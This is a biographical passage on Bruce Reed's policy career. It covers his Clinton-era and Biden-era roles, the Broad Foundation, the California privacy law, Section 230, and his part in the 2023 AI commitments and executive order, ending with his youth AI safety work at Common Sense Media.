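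The argument returned after Biden won the presidency in November 2020. Kuttner (2020) reported that Reed was in line to run the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget and reviews new regulations. Kuttner thought a "deficit hawk" was wrong for the job when the pandemic called for heavy borrowing and interest rates were near zero. Heflin (2020) found similar fears among liberal groups rallying against the nomination, and quoted an old memo in which Reed and a co-author had urged Democrats to "think twice before spending the tax dollars they worked so hard to earn".

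Justice Democrats, a group that backs left-wing candidates, started a petition against Reed. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Ilhan Omar and Rashida Tlaib were the first sitting members of Congress to sign it, according to the Axios article *AOC and Ilhan Omar want to block Biden’s former chief of staff* (2020). Biden's transition team did not reply to Axios's request for comment.

Biden nominated Neera Tanden for the budget post and on 22 December named Reed a deputy chief of staff. Common Dreams (2020) reported that Reed's appointment also alarmed progressives. It is unclear whether the petition kept Reed from getting the budget job. Kuttner had mentioned another obstacle: Reed and his main rivals were all white men, and Biden had promised a diverse administration.

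### Chief of staff to Vice President Biden

Reed had gone straight from the commission to Biden's office. Roll Call's *Biden Announces Bruce Reed as New Chief of Staff* (2011) dates the announcement to 14 January 2011. He replaced Ron Klain, the friend who had recommended him to Biden as a speechwriter in 1987. The DLC closed a few weeks later.

No oral history covers this period the way Reed's 2004 interviews cover the Clinton years. The fullest account is Lederman's *Reed's influence wide, deep*, an Associated Press profile from March 2013, for which Reed declined to be interviewed. It relied mainly on his friends and colleagues, who described him as cautious and meticulous, and Biden, his boss, as talkative and unrehearsed. Reed attended the 7:40 meeting at which Obama's senior advisers set the day's agenda, and he sat in with the president's economic team. When Biden negotiated with Republicans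 in Congress, Reed was often the only other person on the phone.

Those negotiations covered the "fiscal cliff", large tax increases and spending cuts due to take effect at the start of 2013. Biden reached a deal with Senate Republicans at New Year. White House officials told Lederman that Reed had helped Biden judge which battles to fight and how far to push. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Tiger of the Week*, citing *The Washington Post*, called Reed a key negotiator in a series of budget talks. None of these accounts attributes a specific term of a deal to him.

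More is known about Reed's work on guns. On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Five days later Obama asked Biden to draw up proposals. Biden, Cabinet members and White House staff then held 22 meetings with 229 organisations, according to the White House's *Vice President Joe Biden Meets With Groups To Develop Proposals*. Lederman described Reed as the chief architect of the resulting plan. It combined background checks for all gun buyers, which most voters supported, with a new ban on assault weapons to replace the one in the 1994 crime law, which had expired in 2004.

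Almost nobody expected the ban to pass the Senate, and some observers suspected that the White House had included it to have something to give up. Galston told Lederman that he "saw Bruce's fingerprints all over it", meaning that Reed aimed high but knew the difference between the best and the attainable. In February 2013, the White House's *Update from Bruce Reed on the President's Plan to Reduce Gun Violence* (2013) reported good progress. In April the Senate rejected the ban, and a compromise on background checks that had looked attainable also failed, with 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

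By October, gun-control groups said Biden and Reed no longer took part in the White House's long-term planning with them, according to a report that the gun lobby NRA-ILA reposted on its website as *Obama administration holding regular meetings with gun control groups* (2013). The administration's attention had moved from Congress to the states.

### The Broad Foundation and Civic

On 13 November 2013 the Eli and Edythe Broad Foundation in Los Angeles named Reed its first president, due to start in mid-December. In the House Oversight Committee's *Interview of Bruce Reed* (2025), he said he had left to run a foundation and "try to earn enough to put my kids through college". His salary was $595,240 on the foundation's tax return for 2014, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Los Angeles's Powerful Broad Foundation Names New President*.

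Eli Broad, a billionaire businessman, stayed on as chairman of his foundation, which had spent more than $580 million on public schools since 1999. It trained people to run urban school districts and supported charter schools, which receive public money but operate outside the usual district management. A few months before Reed's appointment, it gave $5 million to Success Academy, a charter network, as EdWeek Market Brief's *Broad Foundation Taps White House Adviser for Top Spot* noted. The foundation also backed a lawsuit against California's job protections for teachers.

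The clearest change during Reed's presidency of the Broad Foundation came in February 2015, when the foundation suspended its best-known award, an annual $1 million prize for urban school districts. The Broad Foundation (2015) said that results in big cities were sluggish and that the prize no longer suited a system with so many charter schools. Its reviewers usually chose four or five finalists but found only two in 2014. The foundation kept a $250,000 prize for charter school organisations.

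It is doubtful how far the decision to suspend the prize was Reed's. In the Los Angeles Times' *Broad Foundation suspends $1-million prize for urban school districts* (2015), Reed said that Broad had watched the prize closely and grown more concerned. According to Education Week (2015), the president of the California Federation of Teachers responded that the further Broad and his foundation stayed from public education, the better.

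Reed said the foundation now wanted more and better charter schools, and more states to follow Louisiana and Tennessee in taking over failing schools. He did not pursue this for long. *Paul Pastorek, Former Louisiana Ed. Chief, Joins Broad Foundation’s Education Team* (Superville, 2015) reported on 17 July 2015 that Reed was leaving to work on "domestic issues" and writing. He stayed on as an adviser until 31 August. The foundation then had no president for a year.

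Reed next worked at Civic, a bipartisan company that develops policy ideas for foundations, companies and politicians. An Aspen Institute biography calls him its chief executive and co-founder, and places the job after the Broad Foundation. Civic now lists John Bridgeland, a former aide to George W. Bush, as founder and chief executive, though the two descriptions may come from different times. Reed's start date is uncertain, but he had left by January 2021, when he joined the Biden White House.

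### The California privacy law

Reed also began working on technology policy in 2015, when he became a senior adviser to Common Sense Media. The group's founder, Jim Steyer, wanted tighter rules on what technology companies could do with children's data, and the best chance of getting them was in California.

Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had become alarmed about how much companies knew about their users. According to CalMatters' *How did California's new law come about?*, he spent $3.2 million to put a privacy measure before the state's voters in November 2018. Technology companies, which had blocked a privacy bill in the legislature the year before, set aside $1 million to fight the measure but then decided that they did not want to campaign publicly against privacy. A law passed by voters is also much harder for legislators to amend. Mactaggart agreed to withdraw his measure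 if the legislature passed an acceptable bill.

Reed negotiated with legislators and the industry on behalf of the measure's backers, according to Insurance Journal's *Top Biden Tech Advisor Is Critic of Internet Firms* (2020). He worked with Apple to make sure it could accept the wording. The threat of a popular vote gave him leverage, much as Clinton's executive actions had over Congress in 1996. Both houses passed the California Consumer Privacy Act unanimously, and the governor signed it on 28 June 2018.

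The act took effect in 2020 and applied to companies above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of $25 million. It gave Californians the right to:

- find out what personal information a company has collected about them, and why
- have the company delete it, with some exceptions
- tell the company not to sell it
- receive the same service and price if they use these rights

A company also needed permission to sell the data of anyone under 16, and a parent had to give it if the child was under 13. In return for accepting these rules, the companies won limits on lawsuits. Individuals could sue over certain data breaches, but only the state attorney general could enforce the rest of the act. Voters strengthened it in November 2020.

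Accounts differ on how much credit Reed deserves. IAPP's *How Biden's top tech adviser helped shape the CCPA* quotes state senator Bob Hertzberg, one of the bill's sponsors, as saying it "would not have happened without Bruce". But IAPP's *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature?* credits "three obscure civilians", including Mactaggart. These claims are compatible, because Mactaggart's money and signatures forced the legislature to act, and Reed helped find terms the companies would not fight.

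### Section 230 and social media

In March 2019 Biden asked Reed to join his presidential campaign. Reed travelled with him as a policy adviser, sitting beside him in the van for up to 500 miles a day, but the job took only about half his time. He continued to advise Common Sense Media, and in October 2020 he and Steyer published an essay on Section 230 in Steyer's anthology *Which Side of History?*

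Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. A person libelled on a social network can sue whoever wrote the post but generally not the company. Congress passed the provision in 1996, after a New York court held that a service could be liable for users' posts because it moderated them. That ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate.

Reed and Steyer called Section 230 an enemy of children and said it gave companies a financial incentive to encourage hate. They argued that outrage kept people on a site, which sold more advertising, and that companies did not have to pay for the harm. They wanted Congress to scrap the provision and start again. Under their proposal, a company would share responsibility for harmful posts if it sold advertising beside them or if its algorithms promoted them.

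Defenders of Section 230, including Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote it, answer that the provision allows companies to remove harmful posts without becoming liable for everything they miss. They expect that without it, cautious companies would delete lawful posts that might bring a lawsuit, and small sites would close because they could not afford to defend themselves. They also point out that the First Amendment protects most hateful speech, so companies would often win lawsuits over it but still have to pay their lawyers.

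One difficulty with the test Reed and Steyer proposed is that a rule limited to promoted or profitable posts would still cover most of what people see on social networks, which use algorithms to rank almost everything they show and place advertising throughout. Biden took a blunter position, telling *The New York Times* in an interview published in January 2020 that Section 230 should be revoked immediately.

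## Leading AI policy under Biden, and after

Reed returned to the White House in January 2021 as deputy chief of staff for policy and stayed for all four years of Biden's term. He oversaw policy development across the administration and the drafting of the State of the Union address. The post had no fixed subject, and it covered technology because Reed held it. In November 2020, Insurance Journal had called him the president-elect's top technology adviser. Reed has often said that he is not a technical expert.

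AI became a large part of Reed's job after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In Sidecar's podcast *From White House Strategy to Youth Safety Tools*, recorded after he left government, Reed said a few officials had already been worrying about such systems for national security reasons, but "most of us didn't see it coming". The administration had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a framework for managing AI risks, but companies were free to ignore both.

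Biden first saw ChatGPT in about April 2023, when Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, demonstrated it for him. They asked it about an obscure legal case Biden knew, then had it explain the case as if to a first grader, write a legal brief and write a song. According to the magazine profile *Arati Prabhakar*, Biden immediately wanted to know how people would use it.

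### The voluntary commitments

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other officials, including Reed and Prabhakar, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. Biden dropped in to tell them they had to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. The White House (2023) listed three main topics: how much the companies should disclose, how to test their systems, and how to protect those systems from attack. The companies then asked for another meeting on cybersecurity, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the administration's July fact sheet.

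Reed later said the companies were willing to negotiate at the White House because competitors risk breaking competition law if they agree on common practices among themselves. "We were the table they could gather around," he said. He also said they were eager to make promises because they needed the public to trust a new product.

On 21 July Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

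- test major new models before release, partly with outside experts, for risks such as help with weapons, hacking and self-replication
- work towards sharing information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws
- develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images
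- publish reports on each major new model's abilities and limits
- give priority to research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

An outsider could check some of these promises, such as the one to publish reports, but would find it much harder to show that a company had failed to give research "priority". The commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, so GPT-4, the best model OpenAI had released, was exempt. The text had no deadlines, no inspector and no penalties. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

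The government did have one indirect way to enforce the promises. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and has treated broken public promises as deception. But this would only help against a company that had misled people, and would not let the government keep an unsafe model off the market.

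### The 2023 AI order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Reed called the drafting "quite a scramble" and believed the order was the longest in American history, partly because Cabinet members were so excited about AI that each wanted something for their own department. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), takes up 36 pages in the Federal Register.

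Its strongest provision was a duty to report. Within 90 days, the commerce secretary had to require companies developing the most powerful models, or intending to, to keep the government informed about:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response

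The order defined these models as large, general-purpose systems that could pose a serious security risk, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons, or by evading human control. A company cannot know all of a model's abilities before training it, but it can estimate how much computing the training will take. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical criteria, the reporting duty therefore applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

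Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The rule covered machines at one site, joined by fast connections, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Real training runs take longer because no cluster works at its maximum all the time.

The reporting rules were based on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents emergency control over domestic industry. Both Trump and Biden had used it during the pandemic. An expert told Fortune (2023) that the government could sue a company that refused to comply. But the order did not require companies to get a licence, so a company that reported alarming test results could still release the model.

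Most of the order consisted of tasks for federal agencies, with deadlines counted from the day Biden signed it. They included:

| Deadline | Responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Commerce | Propose a rule requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models |
| 90 days | Agencies overseeing critical infrastructure | Assess the risks of using AI in their sectors |
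| 150 days | Treasury | Publish advice for financial institutions on AI and cybersecurity |
| 180 days | Defense and Homeland Security | Complete trials of AI that finds and fixes flaws in government software |
| 270 days | Commerce | Issue guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-team testing |
| 270 days | Energy | Plan tools to test whether models could assist nuclear, chemical or biological threats |
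| 365 days | State and the US Agency for International Development | Publish a guide to using AI in poorer countries |

### Voice cloning and fake images

Reed's best-known remarks on AI come from an Associated Press interview that Fortune carried on the day of the signing. In it he mostly described Biden's worries rather than his own. Reed said Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could take three seconds of a person's voice and turn it into "an entire fake conversation". The Associated Press linked Biden's push to label AI-generated material to these demonstrations. Biden also wanted to stop scammers from phoning older people in the voice of a relative.

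At Camp David, the two men had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden had not been worried before, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The anecdote became popular, but the film is unlikely to have prompted the order, because Biden had by then been hearing from scientists, executives and campaigners for months.

On the Sidecar podcast, Reed said that fake recordings could make it harder for people to trust their government, their employer or a voice on the phone. He said voice scams had so far been rarer than he had expected. Someone had tried one on his elderly relatives, who were "too hard of hearing to fall for it". He took weapons and cyberattacks seriously but said that in the near term he worried more about AI making the habits of social media worse. Like Reed, Biden thought the government had acted too late on social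 media.

### The White House AI Council

The order created a White House AI Council to coordinate agencies and see that they carried out AI policy on time. It named the deputy chief of staff for policy as chair, which gave Reed his first formal role in AI. The council had 28 other designated members, including most of the Cabinet, the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Reed could invite other agencies and set up subgroups, but he could not give a department orders or money. The members did share a list of deadlines, unlike the domestic secretaries he had brought together under Clinton.

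Reed convened the council in late January 2024, just after the first deadlines passed. The White House announced that agencies had completed every 90-day task. The Commerce Department had begun requiring reports on powerful models and large computing clusters. Nine agencies had sent the Department of Homeland Security risk assessments covering every critical infrastructure sector. The National Science Foundation, with 11 federal partners and more than 25 outside ones, had launched a pilot programme to give researchers computing power, data and models.

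The agencies reported on their own work, and completing a task did not always mean a policy was in force. The rule for cloud companies, for example, was only a draft, because the order had asked the Commerce Department to propose a rule. Even so, 90 days was fast for this much coordination between departments.

### Who was behind the policy

Politico called Reed Biden's "AI Whisperer". When Common Sense Media hired him in 2025, it said he had led the government-wide effort behind both the commitments and the order. *Kids and AI* (2025), Creative Collaboration's repost of an interview from that April, also credited him with leading the work with the companies. Reed was more modest about the order, telling Sidecar that "a couple of great people", whom he did not name, were "really driving the bus on that".

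Two likely candidates are Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, and Elizabeth Kelly, an economic policy aide. When the Commerce Department chose Kelly to run its new AI Safety Institute in February 2024, it called her a driving force behind the domestic parts of the order. Both worked on AI policy full time or nearly so, while Reed also oversaw the rest of the president's agenda.

Prabhakar also has a strong claim to credit for the order. According to the profile that described her demonstration to Biden, it might not have happened without her. She had the scientific staff and technical background that Reed lacked. But magazine profiles tend to make their subjects seem indispensable, and Biden would surely have encountered ChatGPT without her.

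Harris led the May meeting with the companies, met consumer, labour and civil rights groups in July, and represented the United States at the British summit on AI safety that November. In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (Harris, 2023), she connected AI with her work against online scams as California's attorney general. These were important public duties, but they do not show how much of either text she shaped.

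Barack Obama's part was less visible. According to TheBlaze's summary of an NBC News report, Biden and Obama discussed AI by phone in June 2023, and Biden asked Obama to advise the White House team. Obama then kept in touch with Reed, chief of staff Jeff Zients and national security adviser Jake Sullivan, and helped persuade companies to accept the commitments. The account came from aides to the two presidents, who had reason to present both men favourably. The effort was already under way when Obama joined, as the companies had been to the White House in May.

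Reed's strongest claim to credit is that, as a senior official, he kept the agencies and companies working towards the same texts. He had the rank to settle disputes and an office close to the president, and he had negotiated with technology companies over the California privacy law. It is unclear how much of the executive order he wrote.

### Criticism of the commitments and the order

Many critics thought the White House had asked for too little. TechRadar's *AI companies voluntarily commit to better safety and transparency* objected that the July promises carried no consequences for companies that broke them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House, replied in VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* that even voluntary efforts taught companies how to organise for safety. The administration had called the commitments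 "only a first step" towards binding rules, but Congress passed no general AI safety law before Biden left office.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, raised a similar objection to the order. He complained of "a huge gap between goals and reality" in a comment reproduced in ITIF's *White House Offers a New Strategy for AI — and Picks New Fights* (2023). Reed answered that an executive order cannot exceed the president's legal authority. That explains why the order created no licensing system, but it does not address Castro's doubt that agencies could deliver everything on such a long list.

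From the other side, Wolfe (2023) greeted the order in the libertarian magazine *Reason* with "Regulation comes for us all". Reed told Sidecar that it "was never a heavy handed regulation". He was largely right about the private sector, because the main reporting duty fell on a handful of companies. But in a May interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, he overstated the case by saying that companies had voluntarily agreed to all of the Biden administration's guardrails on the most advanced models. The reporting duty was compulsory, and the White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" companies to report.

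Critics also objected to outside influence on the order. Politico reported in December 2023 that researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, had helped draft it, and that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and known for its concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Critics feared that the foundation's priorities had drawn attention away from harms people were already suffering, such as discrimination. But the companies had agreed in July to test for biological, cyber and self-replication risks, so these subjects were not a late addition. The order also had long sections on civil rights, workers and consumers, which labour and civil rights groups had pressed the White House to address. Government drafters often ask specialists for help, though the public should be told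 who funds those specialists.

### Revocation

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a legal note from Counsel Stack. In a second order (Federal Register, 2025), he told three of his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Presidents can cancel their predecessors' executive orders without asking Congress. The executive actions Reed had promoted in 1995 and 1996 shared this weakness.

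The reporting duty lost its basis when Trump revoked the order. The companies' commitments did not depend on the order, since they were meant to last until regulations covered the same issues, but they remained as hard to enforce as before. Guidance that agencies had already published was still available. The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Reed said that "a lot of this stuff is still in effect", without giving a list.

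### Common Sense Media

On 31 March 2025 Common Sense Media appointed Reed head of its AI work. In its announcement, *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025), Reed said that AI should help rather than hurt the young people "whose future it will shape".

His main concern since then has been AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. He thinks they are too agreeable, because a real friend sometimes disagrees or tells you to slow down. He wants companies to make them less addictive and to refer a child in trouble to a human adult. On Sidecar he overstated the evidence when he said that a third of children would rather talk to a chatbot than to a person. According to Hendrix, Common Sense Media's research showed that nearly a third found such conversations at least as satisfying as talking to friends, which includes those who had no preference.

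Reed also worries about jobs. He told Sidecar that the country was "woefully unprepared" for AI to replace lawyers, programmers and others who had spent years and a lot of money on their training. He said the government might find a way to replace their income, but it would be harder to replace the sense of purpose people get from work. He suggested national service, which he had also proposed in *The Plan* in 2006, as part of the answer.

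In May 2026 the group launched the Youth AI Safety Institute, with Reed in charge and a budget of $20 million a year. It tests AI products that children use and publishes risk ratings. Reed made the case for it in *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* (2026). He wrote that after a federal agency began testing whether pyjamas caught fire, American deaths from fires in children's clothing fell from one a week to two a year. He also cited crash tests for cars and safety standards for hairdryers. Pyjamas are an awkward example for an institute that only evaluates products, because pyjama makers had to meet a federal standard. Reed accepts that ratings are not enough and says that states and Congress must write the rules.

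The institute takes money from companies whose products it rates. Its backers include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, as well as the Walton Family Foundation and Pinterest. Reed told Hendrix that companies "have no say in the tests and the results" or in what the institute publishes. Common Sense Media had already rated ChatGPT "high risk" and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, "moderate risk". In October 2026 KQED's *ChatGPT for Teens Has Special Safeguards* reported the group's finding that most of the safeguards in OpenAI's version for teenagers failed. That result hardly looks like a favour to a funder. But Claude, made by another funder, had the mildest of the ratings Hendrix listed, and outsiders would need published test methods to judge whether it deserved that rating.

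Reed told Hendrix that Washington was "largely absent" and that the best hope lay with the states. He said Common Sense Media had helped pass two California laws, one on transparency for advanced models and one on age checks for users, and he expected the state to adopt strong rules for chatbots. He also praised Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, for her work on AI companions. He would prefer national laws but believes a strong California law can become the national standard, as he thinks the state's 2018 privacy law did. Asked about outright bans on AI in schools, he said the institute would not campaign for anything and that bans could run into legal trouble.

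By August, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper for ITIF, Ambrose (2026) warned that companies would face a patchwork of rules that still failed to protect children. She argued that age checks and blanket bans had not worked for social media, and preferred parental controls, industry standards and measures aimed at documented harms. Like Ambrose, Reed wants companies to publish more and parents to have better information, but they disagree about whether to wait for a single national approach or let states act first.

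In May 2026, Reed wrote that the Trump administration was reviving advance review of the most powerful AI models after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, whose abilities had raised security concerns. In June Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release.
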